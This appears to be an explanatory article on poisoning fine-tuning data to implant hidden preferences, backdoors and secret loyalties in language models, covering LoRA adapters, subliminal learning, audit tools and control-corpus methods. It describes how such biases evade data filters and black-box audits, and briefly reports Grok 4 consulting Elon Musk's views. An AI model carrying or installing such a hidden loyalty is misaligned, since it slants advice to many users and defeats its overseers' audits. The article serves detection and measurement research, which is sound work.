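# Implanting hidden preferences in language models through poisoned fine-tuning data

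## What a hidden preference is and how fine-tuning can install one

A hidden preference is a language model's tendency, installed by training and unknown to the model's users, to favour or disfavour a particular thing, called the target. Experimenters have used owls, Fanta, the United Kingdom, Catholicism and an unnamed politician as targets. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a general model to a job or a manner of answering. Experimenters install a preference deliberately by fine-tuning a model on a dataset they have altered, called a poisoned corpus, and then check how strongly the preference shows and whether an outsider could find it. The poison fraction is the share of examples in the corpus that carry the alteration.

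Models now recommend products, look up information and help to screen job candidates. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) argues that a biased model can steer such decisions at scale. A popular model biased toward one brand gives the same slanted advice to everyone who asks, so it can mislead far more people than a shop assistant paid by that brand.

### Fine-tuning as a push on probabilities

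A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In supervised fine-tuning the trainer supplies pairs, each made of a prompt *x* and the answer *y* that the model ought to give, and adjusts the model's weights θ (the numbers inside the network) until those answers become more probable. Training drives down a quantity called the loss:

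$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\log p_\theta\left(y_{i,t}\mid x_i,\, y_{i,<t}\right)$$

Here *N* is the number of pairs, and the inner sum runs over the tokens of each answer. A token adds 2.30 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.1, and 0.11 if the model gave it 0.9. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) writes the same objective as a sum of log-probabilities to maximise. No term in the objective measures whether an answer is true or fair. If the supplied answers lean one way, a model that leans the same way has a lower loss.

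The training software lowers the loss in small steps. For each batch of examples, it computes which change in each weight would make the given answers more probable, and moves every weight slightly in that direction. Most examples call for different changes, since a recipe and a tax question have little in common, and much of their effect cancels out. A preference that runs through thousands of examples moves the weights in the same direction each time, so its effect adds up. If the unrelated changes behaved like coin flips, each moving a weight one unit left or right, ten thousand of them would leave a net movement of about 100 units, while ten thousand changes in one direction would leave 10,000. Real gradients are messier, but this is roughly why a preference too faint to notice in any single answer can still end up in the weights.

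Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, work through a case simple enough to solve by hand. Take a classifier that adds up one weight for each phrase in a text and calls the text positive if the total score *s* is high. Train it on a text labelled "positive" in which some phrase *T* occurs *x* times. The gradient of the loss with respect to that phrase's weight is

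$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1+e^{s}}$$

which is negative whatever the rest of the text contains. Training moves weights against the gradient, so every such example raises the weight of *T*. The push also fades as the lesson sinks in: with one occurrence it is 0.5 when the score is 0 and about 0.02 when the score is 4. A language model is nothing like this linear, and the calculation is only an intuition. Talaei and colleagues build a similar picture into their theory of large models, where they split the effect of fine-tuning into a coherent part that shifts the same tokens across many prompts and a diffuse remainder. They assume that split and give reasons for it; they do not prove it.

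A preference installed by fine-tuning lasts because it is stored in the model's weights. A developer could also bias a model by adding a hidden instruction to every conversation, but users sometimes extract such instructions, and an investigator can find them in the logs. Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, point out that a bias from training needs no intervention once the model is in use.

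### LoRA

Many of the experiments, and a great deal of ordinary fine-tuning, do not change all the weights. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu and colleagues introduced at Microsoft. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and learns a correction to it, ΔW, in the form of a product of two thin matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B is *d* × *r* and A is *r* × *k*, where the rank *r* is a small number the trainer picks. The layer originally computed W₀x for an input *x*, and now computes W₀x + BAx, usually with a constant scaling factor on the second term. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model, the model as it was before this fine-tuning.

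A 4096 × 4096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, and full fine-tuning may change every one of them. At rank 8, B holds 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers and A holds the same number, so LoRA trains 65,536 numbers, one for every 256 in the original matrix. This limits the correction LoRA can make. A reduces the input to eight numbers, and B uses them to combine eight fixed directions into the change added to the layer's output. Whether this limit makes a hidden preference easier or harder to install has to be tested by experiment, and the answer is less obvious than it seems.

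People use LoRA mainly because it takes less memory and storage than full fine-tuning. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and in one configuration they cut the file stored for each fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Storing a hundred versions therefore takes about 354 gigabytes, including the base model they share, instead of 35 terabytes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) reports experiments with ranks from 1 to 512, in which LoRA with the right settings matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction datasets but fell behind when the dataset was too large for the adapter's capacity.

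A 35-megabyte file is also easy to distribute. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, hosts hundreds of thousands of such adapters. Users download one, merge it into the specified base model and use the result, often after only a quick check. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that no institution reviews these files and that their weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour.

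### Preference, backdoor and secret loyalty

The simplest case is an always-on preference. The model favours Fanta whenever soft drinks come up, whoever is asking and however they phrase it.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only with its trigger, which may be a string, a topic or a situation. Someone who does not know the trigger sees an ordinary model. The distinction between a backdoor and an always-on preference is not sharp, because a preference also appears only when its topic comes up. Yan and colleagues treat "discussing Joe Biden" as a trigger scenario and acknowledge in a footnote that they use the word "backdoor" loosely. In practice, the cases differ in who sets off the behaviour. Ordinary users often mention soft drinks and presidents, but only someone who knows a random password will type it.

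A model has a secret loyalty if its outputs or actions serve the interests of a specific actor, called the principal, without the knowledge of operators, auditors and users. This definition comes from *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026. The principal could be a state, a company or an executive. The companion post *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* sorts such models along two scales. The first is how widely the loyalty activates, from only when the model sees a single password to whenever it finds an opportunity, and the second is how freely the model acts, from giving one fixed output to doing whatever would help the principal most. The post's closest example from real use is Grok 4, which in July 2025 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive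 questions. Its developer, xAI, described this as unintended.

A model that names the United Kingdom as its favourite country has a preference, but it would count as loyal only if it acted on behalf of a British principal. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place their own models between a fixed-trigger backdoor and a full secret loyalty, because the behaviour serves one politician under a narrow condition that many different conversations can meet.

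Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, rank the simplest case, systematic ideological bias, as the least concerning of the three forms of subversion they list, below backdoors and secret loyalties, because evaluators can expose it by asking repeatedly about politically sensitive topics. Their reasoning seems right for a broad slant, such as sympathy for a ruling party, but it applies less well to a preference for a single soft drink. Talaei and colleagues start from the problem that anyone looking for such a preference has to guess its topic, which the person who installed it already knows.

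### Who could alter the corpus

Yan and colleagues assume that the developer is honest and that the attacker can only slip a small amount of data into the developer's fine-tuning set, without access to the training code. The attacker can publish a dataset and promote it until a developer adopts it, or sell annotation services and deliver poisoned annotations. Both are plausible because developers buy or download data to save money. Wan and colleagues note that some companies also train on examples their users submit, which makes users another possible source of poisoned data.

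At a large AI company, an employee is more likely than an outsider to poison the training data. Banerjee and Aarne observe that most data for the later stages of training comes from private sources, so an outsider's main obstacle is getting access. An insider can also study the company's data filters before writing poisoned examples. They suspect that companies check later-stage data less carefully than the web text used in the first stage, because companies expect trouble from the public internet and tend to underestimate the risk from colleagues. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers because states have strong strategic motives, ample resources and a record of similar operations. They note that a foreign intelligence service may recruit the insider.

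The publisher of an adapter is in a stronger position than any of these. In Lelle's threat model, the publisher controls the training data and procedure, and can test the adapter for as long as they like before uploading it. They cannot alter the base model, whose published weights anyone can verify, and they do not control how the person who downloads the adapter runs it or what that person types. That user gets the adapter's weights and a description, but cannot confirm what data it was trained on.

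The sources disagree about money as a motive. Banerjee and Aarne leave financially motivated criminals off their list of main threats, arguing that corrupting a frontier model takes great effort for little return. Talaei and colleagues imagine a model that covertly advertises a product, and Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) included Tesla and Starbucks among the targets in *PoisonBench* to imitate commercial propaganda. These positions can be reconciled, because a firm that wants a model to praise its product does not need to break into a leading laboratory if it can supply the fine-tuning data for a shopping assistant.

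### Two rates

The expression rate of a hidden preference is the share of relevant questions on which the model shows the preference. Papers also use other names for this rate, including attack success rate, preference transfer and activation rate. The leakage rate is the share of unrelated questions on which the target appears.

Talaei and colleagues measure expression by asking 50 questions on the topic, such as what the model's favourite animal is, and counting the answers that contain the keyword. They measure leakage the same way, using 60 open-ended questions about other subjects. A model that says "owl" in 30 answers to the first set and none to the second would have an expression rate of 60% and a leakage rate of zero. They call a model stealthy when its expression rate has risen but its leakage rate has stayed at the base model's level. Because the leakage test is small, a model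 with no hits in 60 questions could still have a true leakage rate close to 5%.

Neither rate means much alone, because models have leanings before anyone tampers with them. In the experiments of Yan and colleagues, the clean model already answered 10% of questions about abortion negatively, but none of those about Joe Biden. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) therefore counts a preference as transferred only if the target has become more probable than in both the base model and a control model fine-tuned on data generated without the preference. A keyword count has another weakness, since a model may have started to say a word more often without preferring what it refers to. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) check for this by also asking for the model's *least* favourite things. If the target comes up there too, the model has learned to mention it more often rather than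 to prefer it.

### Where an auditor can look

Depending on their access, an auditor can look for a hidden preference in the training data, the model's answers, or the differences between the model and its base. A developer who bought a dataset can read it before training. Someone who downloaded an adapter cannot read the training data, but can compare the fine-tuned weights with the base model's. A customer who uses the model over the internet can usually examine only its answers.

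Reading the data can catch poison before anyone pays for a training run, if the poison is visible in the text. Questioning the model requires only access to it, but the auditor has to guess what to ask about. Comparing the model with its base, which researchers call model diffing, can avoid that problem. Talaei and colleagues observe that a model with an installed preference assigns slightly different probabilities from its base on every prompt, even prompts unrelated to the target, because training cannot confine its effects to one topic. But fine-tuning on clean data shifts probabilities too, so the auditor has to distinguish the preference from harmless changes. The auditor also needs the right base model, which the seller of a finished product may not supply.

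Much of the questioning is now done by automated auditors, which are agents built on a language model that interview another model and have the transcripts scored. The best known is Petri (Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions), which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. An audit involves an auditor model, a target model (the one under test) and a judge model. It begins with a seed instruction, a short plain-language description of what the researcher wants to probe. The auditor uses this to plan the audit, writes a system prompt for the target and plays the part of the user. It can invent tools and fake their results, or roll the conversation back and try a different approach. According to the documentation of Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a conversation runs to 30 turns by default. The judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as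 sycophancy and justifies the scores in writing, citing particular messages. The current version has more than 170 ready-made seed instructions and 38 scoring dimensions.

Petri has become something of a standard. The UK's AI Security Institute uses it as a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI company controls it. But Petri is not well suited to finding hidden preferences, because its ready-made seeds and scores concern harmful conduct such as deception, and a fondness for Fanta seems harmless. Talaei and colleagues had to write their own guidelines and scoring dimensions before using it. Because each audit takes a different course, they ran 30 per model and reported the share that identified the preference. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released a second tool,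 *AuditBench*, which includes an auditing agent and 56 model organisms, which are models given a known flaw so that others can test detection methods on them.

### From visible to invisible poison

Before 2025, most studies used poisoned examples that openly showed the behaviour being planted. In 2023 Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples could make a model treat a chosen phrase as positive, even in tasks with no poisoned examples. In the same year Yan and colleagues replaced 52 of the 52,000 examples in Alpaca, a public instruction dataset, and the share of negative answers about Joe Biden rose from 0% to 40%. *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues, followed in 2024. According to Lamerton and Roger, its main finding was that backdoors can persist through safety training, and that training against them can hide them instead of removing them. *PoisonBench*, which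 first circulated in 2024, studied preference data, where each example pairs a better answer with a worse one. Fu and colleagues altered 3% of such a dataset so that a trigger would make a model mention a brand or a political name, and tested this on 22 models. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised mentions by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by about 82 points in the most susceptible.

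In all of this work, part of the evidence was visible in the text. For instance, a poisoned example about Biden contained negative statements about him. Yan and colleagues accordingly found that filtering out low-quality examples was an effective defence. Wan and colleagues removed many of their poisoned examples by flagging training examples with unusually high loss, though this also removed a moderate amount of good data.

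In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect they called subliminal learning. One model, the teacher, has a preference and writes unrelated training data, such as strings of numbers. A second model, the student, trains on that data and acquires the preference, though the data never mentions the preference's target. The effect had major limitations as a practical threat. Draganov and colleagues note that it nearly vanished when teacher and student came from different model families, and *Subliminal Steering* found meaningful transfer in only one of four models tested when a system prompt supplied the teacher's preference.

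Work in 2026 closed some of those gaps. Draganov and colleagues used ordinary questions and answers instead of numbers, removed every reference to the target that they could detect, and still saw the preference carry over between model families. None of the 11 data-level defences they tried reliably stopped it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) discusses a variant by Aden-Ali and colleagues that selects pairs from existing preference data instead of using newly written text. The selected pairs look unrelated to the behaviour they produce.

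Examining the data can still help, though. The same paper presents SALVE, a method that recovers descriptions of the hidden trait from data selected in this way. Reading the data also still works against the older, visible kind of poison. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate samples of their training conversations, and it picked out poisoned ones even when they made up a small fraction of the data, though less precisely as that fraction shrank.

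## How a matched control corpus isolates the implanted preference

A student model may name the owl as its favourite animal more often after fine-tuning because of the poisoned examples, but other effects of fine-tuning may also be responsible. Fine-tuning on short answers makes a model terse, and almost any fine-tuning shifts the favourites it gives when asked. Comparing the student with the base model doesn't separate these changes from those caused by the poisoned examples.

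Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on number sequences written by a teacher model instructed to love wolves. Before training, 8.9% of the model's answers about favourite animals contained "wolf". After training, the figure was 50.4% for a student trained at one LoRA rank and 1.0% for a student trained at another. A comparison with the base model alone can't show whether the second student learned an aversion to wolves from this teacher's numbers or whether training on any numbers would have lowered the figure. Testing this requires another student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no instructions about wolves.

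van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, did train such a student, and it helped them read a strange result. When they asked Qwen for its favourite animal, the base model named one about 99% of the time. Students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers did so only about half the time. The student trained on ordinary numbers still managed 99%, so the teachers' preferences had disrupted the answers, and number training in general had not. On politicians, Qwen refused 20–25% of questions both before training and after training on ordinary data, and refused less often after training on data from a politician-loving teacher. Part of the rise in named politicians may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer.

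### The control-adjusted effect

The quantity to measure is the poisoned student's expression rate minus that of a student trained identically on the matched control corpus:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{poisoned}} - p_{\text{control}}$$

The base model still has a use, because it splits the total change into two parts:

$$p_{\text{poisoned}} - p_{\text{base}} = (p_{\text{poisoned}} - p_{\text{control}}) + (p_{\text{control}} - p_{\text{base}})$$

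The last bracket is the effect of fine-tuning without the preference. "Identically" means using the same base model, number of examples, training settings and questions, including any system prompt. The wolf student that reached 50.4% with the system prompt it had trained with reached 12.9% with an empty one.

Here is an invented example. An experimenter asks three models the same 50 questions. The base model names the target once (2%), the control student twice (4%) and the poisoned student 20 times (40%). The total change is 38 points, of which 2 come from fine-tuning as such and 36 from the preference. The usual approximation for a difference between two proportions gives a 95% interval of

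$$36 \pm 1.96 \times 100\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{50} + \frac{0.04 \times 0.96}{50}} = 36 \pm 14.6$$

or roughly 21 to 51 points.

The 2 points hardly matter here, but the effect of clean fine-tuning can matter in other cases. If fine-tuning on clean data had cut the target's rate from 9% to 1% and the poisoned student had stayed at 9%, comparing the student with the base model would have shown no change, even though the implanted preference had raised the rate by 8 points.

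The interval describes only the two models tested. It accounts for random variation in which questions the experimenter asked and which answers the models produced, but not for random variation in training. Another run, with a different random seed or a freshly generated corpus, would give a different pair of models. Asking more questions narrows the interval but doesn't account for this variation between runs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports intervals computed over 500 samples, and with 500 answers per model the invented interval would shrink to about 31 to 41 points. Suppose the experimenter instead repeats the whole procedure five times and finds effects of 36, 12, 55, 8 and 41 points. The average is about 30, and a 95% interval based on the spread between runs goes from about 6 to 55.

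The error bars also depend on which seed changes between runs. Nief and colleagues found that most of the variation in their results came from the seed used to generate the data, and much less from the training seed. They generated six datasets for most experiments. van der Weijden and colleagues ran five training seeds, but for each target all five used the same 10,000 examples. If Nief and colleagues' finding applies to that setup too, van der Weijden and colleagues' error bars are too narrow.

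Some papers report the effect as a log-odds ratio instead of a difference in points. In the invented example, the odds of naming the target are 0.40/0.60 for the poisoned student and 0.04/0.96 for the control. The ratio of these odds is 16, and its natural logarithm is 2.8. The log-odds ratio is useful for comparing targets that start from very different rates, but it can make a tiny change look large. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that Qwen named Trump in about 0.06% of answers after training on ordinary numbers and about 78% after training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, a log-odds ratio of about 8.6. A rise from 0.06% to 0.6% would still give a log-odds ratio of 2.3, though hardly any user would notice it.

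### What each control rules out

The standard control corpus uses the same prompts as the poisoned corpus, answered by the same teacher without the preference. Draganov and colleagues made theirs by deleting the teacher's pro-target system prompt and keeping the request for concise answers. Comparing models trained on the two corpora rules out the prompts, the format, the teacher's general style and fine-tuning itself as explanations for a difference between them.

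A matched control corpus leaves one difference uncontrolled when the experimenter has fine-tuned the teacher to give it the preference, because the poisoned data then comes from an altered model and the control data from an unaltered one. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) controlled for this difference with a placebo teacher. In one set of experiments, teachers learned a preference from synthetic documents about how much people love a certain animal. The placebo teacher started from the same model and also trained on synthetic documents, but these never mentioned animals. In a related set of experiments, where the control students learned from an untuned model's numbers, longer training strengthened the preference and also made the students worse at modelling ordinary text. The control students got worse to a similar degree without acquiring the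 preference, so this decline does not explain the preference.

The control corpus for a backdoored model must include the trigger, because a model trained on an odd string hundreds of times will learn to recognise it whether or not anything unusual follows. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) therefore trained a control for every backdoored model on the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Comparison with these controls showed that two apparent detections were false. Another of their models describes Elon Musk negatively whenever he comes up. Its control discusses him just as often but neutrally, so the two differ only in how they judge him.

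Near-miss examples in the training data make an implanted behaviour narrower. Petrowitsch and colleagues added prompts about 20 other public figures, with neutral answers, to the Musk model's training data. Without them, the model could have fit the data by criticising anyone famous. An experimenter who wants to know how far an implanted preference spreads on its own should therefore use near-misses only in the test.

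Another option is a corpus made in the same way for a different target. If training on cat data makes the model answer "owl" as often as training on owl data does, the cause is something the two corpora share, perhaps the teacher model's enthusiastic tone. Lamerton and Roger's study of loyalty to one politician likewise includes checks with a different politician.

The second target has to be different enough from the first that training on its data doesn't also strengthen the first preference. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) trained students on data from teachers with 30 different favourite colours, and did the same for animals and cities. They then measured how much each student's probability had risen for all 30 possible answers. In 678 of 900 such tests, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite, and in 508 an answer from the same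 group, such as a similar hue, did so. For example, data from a teacher whose favourite was emerald could raise "green" more than "emerald". An emerald corpus would therefore be a poor control for green, since subtracting its effect would remove much of what the experimenter wants to measure.

With many targets, every corpus can serve as a control for the others. Let SL(*z*, *z′*) be the average rise in the log-probability of answer *z′* after training on data from a teacher that favours *z*. Zhao and Zhong centre this table of numbers:

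$$\widetilde{SL}(z,z') = SL(z,z') - \overline{SL}(z,\cdot) - \overline{SL}(\cdot,z') + \overline{SL}$$

The correction subtracts the average lift that this teacher's data gives to all answers and the average lift that this answer gets from all teachers. It then adds back the overall average, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. The remainder is specific to the pairing of teacher and answer. After this correction, related traits still lifted each other more than unrelated ones did in all 30 combinations of model, data type and training method tested.

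### Swapping the names

Experimenters can also build the matching into the test. Take a sentence that ranks one company above another, such as "Boeing's cabins are quieter than Airbus's" (an invented example), and swap the names. The two versions have the same length and the same words. If a model gives the first a higher probability, grammar and topic cannot be the reason. Over *n* such pairs the score is

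$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\log p(y_i^{A>B}\mid x_i) > \log p(y_i^{B>A}\mid x_i)\right]$$

where *x* is the question, *y* is the completion with either *A* or *B* as the winner, and the bracket counts 1 when the inequality holds. The test needs no judge and no keyword count, and it works on models that have not yet learned to answer questions.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used this method to study pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, rather than fine-tuning. They were concerned that biased comments left on public web pages could end up in training text. They chose three pairs of rivals: Citroen and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna. For each pair they wrote 60 questions with answers that favoured the first company, mixed 40 of these into the training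 text and kept 20 for the test. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, with poison making up between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens. They then used unpoisoned data for instruction tuning, which teaches a model to respond to requests.

A score of 50% would mean no lean either way. The clean models scored between 51% and 57%, so even a symmetrical test needs a control. The smallest model at the highest poison fraction scored 23.9 points above 50%, but 18.6 points above a clean model of the same size. The table gives results for three of the five sizes and shows each rise in points above the clean model at the same stage.

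| Model size | Clean score | Rise at 0.001% poison | Rise at 0.1% poison | Rise at 0.1% after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 55.3% | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 53.3% | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 52.5% | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

One poisoned token in 100,000 shifted the largest model's preference by 11 points. Instruction tuning removed most of the preference, and removed more of it in larger models. The remaining rises of two or three points could be due to chance, because there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies.

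Another reason for caution is that the test items came from the same hand-written set as the poison, so a model could score well by learning a sentence pattern that puts Boeing in the winning position. Such a model might not recommend Boeing in a conversation. The name-swap test detects small shifts in probability well, but the rate at which a model expresses the preference on open questions is closer to what users would experience.

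### How controls fail

Mentions of the target are easy to leave in the corpus by mistake. If any remain, the control-adjusted effect still correctly measures what the corpus did, but it no longer shows that the preference was transmitted through innocent-looking text. Draganov and colleagues had already filtered their pro-UK corpus when a language-model judge picked out an answer that listed "bin liners" among party supplies, where an American would have written "trash bags". Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that human readers and language models can often identify the preference by reading this kind of data, and that other researchers attribute the preference's transfer between model families to such traces.

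Filtering only the poisoned corpus can create a new mismatch, because the control keeps examples about Britain that the poisoned corpus has lost. Dropping the same prompts from both corpora prevents this. The corpora should also end up the same size. Van der Weijden and colleagues, for example, generated 30,000 completions per teacher and cut each filtered set to 10,000.

The scoring can hide part of the effect. Nief and colleagues warn that students trained on wolf data often name the wolverine, which a search for "wolf" misses. They think it is unclear how to score such near-matches, but if these answers reflect the preference, the measured effect is too small. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, yet mentioned the target animal in replies to everyday questions, so direct questions alone would miss their preference.

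Choosing settings because they bring out the trait inflates the result. Feng and colleagues tried several learning rates (the size of each training step) for every configuration, discarded those that made the student incoherent, and reported the one with the strongest preference. Trying several was reasonable because the best learning rate depends on the LoRA rank, and using a single rate throughout had misled earlier researchers. The procedure can show whether a preference can transfer at all, but it overstates how much will transfer in an ordinary training run. Suppose that a corpus has no effect and that ten students, trained at ten learning rates, each have a 4% chance of expressing the preference on any question. If each answers 50 questions, the highest observed rate among the ten will be 8% or more in over three-quarters of such experiments.

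A fair comparison gives control students the same chance as poisoned students to score high by luck. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of students under many settings and counted how many poisoned students beat the highest-scoring control. When teacher and student were the same model, 5,806 poisoned students beat it, or 97% of the runs. To estimate the count expected by chance, they shuffled the labels "poisoned" and "control" 20,000 times, and the count was 258 or lower in 95% of the shuffles. When teacher and student differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of the poisoned students still beat every control. This was also far more than expected by chance, but the median rise among them was only 0.8 percentage points. The method is good at detecting an effect, but the count alone does not measure its size.

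A mismatch in length or vocabulary is harder to deal with, partly because a control can also match too much. Tang and colleagues recorded how often a biased teacher used each number, then replaced the numbers in an unbiased model's sequences with random draws at those frequencies. The scrambled sequences still carried 40–92% of the preference in one family of small models, Pythia, and 5–36% in another, OLMo. A control corpus with the poisoned corpus's exact number frequencies would therefore carry part of the preference itself, and subtracting the control's result would remove that part from the measured effect. Experimenters have to match every feature except those that come from the preference, which requires some idea of how the data transmits it.

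Research on a related problem shows how misleading a single control can be. Many AI systems look up passages of text before they answer, and an attacker can plant false ones. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) examined filters for catching planted passages and suspected that the filters were responding to quirks in how researchers build their test sets. In a widely used set, every planted passage begins with a copy of the question it targets. Planted passages can also differ in length from genuine ones. Kumar and Sahaym removed one quirk at a time and measured how many more planted passages got past a filter they had trained.

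| Change to the planted passages | Extra passages missed, medical documents | Extra passages missed, financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the copied question | 0.9 points | 42.1 points |
| Match the length of genuine passages | 98.3 points | 1.4 points |

On medical documents, the filter depended almost entirely on length, so a researcher who only removed the copied question would see almost no change and wrongly conclude that the filter was judging the content. A researcher who only matched the length of financial documents would draw the same wrong conclusion. Kumar and Sahaym point to two published papers that ran one control each and reached opposite conclusions. They recommend running at least two controls and reporting any that make no difference, since that result is evidence that the filter relies on something else.

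Their length control also had a flaw. They had lengthened the planted passages with sentences from genuine documents, which changed the content as well as the length. As a placebo, they added the same sentences with the words shuffled, and their own filter still failed. A second filter, which flags text that a language model rates as improbable, had missed 36% of the passages padded with normal sentences but none of those padded with shuffled words, so its misses were due to the fluency of the padding rather than the length. An earlier draft of their paper had led with that filter's failure, but they withdrew the claim.

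## An owl preference carried by data that never mentions owls

The training data in the best-known experiment on hidden preferences contained only numbers. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a conversation) telling it that it loved owls. They asked this model, the teacher, to continue lists of numbers, and it gave replies such as "285, 574, 384". They discarded any reply that broke a strict numeric format. They then trained a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on the remaining numbers, without the owl instruction. Afterwards, the student named the owl as its favourite animal far more often.

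Cloud and colleagues worked with several OpenAI models and with Qwen2.5, an open model. Studies that follow their recipe usually train the student with ten passes over 10,000 number sequences. *It's Owl in the Numbers* (Zur, Loftus and colleagues, 2025) reports that the owl student trained from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named owls 60% of the time. Open models respond less reliably to this training. Qwen2.5-7B assigns "owl" a probability of about 1% before training, and Zur and colleagues found that training on numbers succeeded for only 7 of 18 animals.

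Students trained on numbers from a teacher told to love a particular animal named that animal more often than the original model did. They also named it more often than a student trained on a matched set of numbers that the model wrote without that instruction. The effect extended to favourite trees, and to teachers that wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers. In the most worrying version, a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning for maths problems, and the filter kept only correct solutions that looked harmless. The student still gave some misaligned answers to unrelated questions, but the control students did not.

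### Looking for the owl in the numbers

The filter might have missed traces of the trait, so Cloud and colleagues searched the data for them. They asked language models to classify the examples, and they put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it could pick up the trait from the prompt alone, without training. Neither method detected the traits reliably, and the researchers found no traces when they read many examples themselves.

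The data seems to contain a pattern specific to the model that generated it. Better evidence for this came from changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher shifted a GPT-4.1 nano student but not a Qwen2.5 student, and most pairings of different OpenAI models failed too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass preferences to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is because both were developed from the same partly trained model. If the numbers carried some obscure meaning to do with owls, any capable model ought to have been able to learn it.

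Later work found ways to read that pattern. *It's Owl in the Numbers* reports that certain numbers turn up more often in one animal's dataset than in the others, often enough to identify many of the animals from number counts alone. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* goes further with SALVE, the method that recovers a description of the trait. SALVE looks for the system prompt *s* that makes the numbers *y* most probable, given the requests *x* and a model whose weights θ₀ stay fixed:

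$$\min_s\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[-\log p_{\theta_0}(y\mid x,s)\right]$$

In theory, with unlimited and unfiltered data, no prompt predicts the teacher's data better than the one the teacher had. There are too many possible sentences to search, so SALVE first tunes a block of 128 vectors that stand in for the words of a system prompt. It then asks the model to repeat its system prompt in plain language, and keeps the sentences that best predict the numbers. The average loss on held-out data from four animal teachers was 0.516 with Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary prompt, 0.410 with the teacher's true prompt and 0.437 with SALVE's reconstructions. The right animal appeared in SALVE's reconstruction in 18 of 20 runs, but never in the results of seven established prompt-optimisation methods, each run 20 times.

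Running the model that wrote the examples can therefore reveal the trait, even though reading the examples does not. Detection also depends on how the teacher acquired its preference. When the experimenters altered the teacher's internal activations instead of its prompt, SALVE identified the animal in only 22 of 108 runs.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher. This holds for any inputs, which is why data unrelated to owls can pass on the preference.

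A short calculation for squared error gives the idea. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and δ the small change that produced the teacher. On some input, let *J* be the matrix of derivatives that says how the outputs respond to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by roughly *Jδ*. A student that takes one step of size η to shrink half the squared difference changes its weights by

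$$\Delta\theta = \eta J^{\top}J\delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \delta\cdot\Delta\theta = \eta\,\lVert J\delta\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's change. Suppose a model has two weights, with δ = (0.3, 0.1) and *J* = (1, 2) on a number prompt. The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 0.5. With η = 0.1, the student moves by (0.05, 0.10), and the dot product of this step with δ is 0.025. If the student had started from different weights than the teacher, the gap between their outputs would mostly reflect differences unrelated to owls, and the dot product could be positive or negative.

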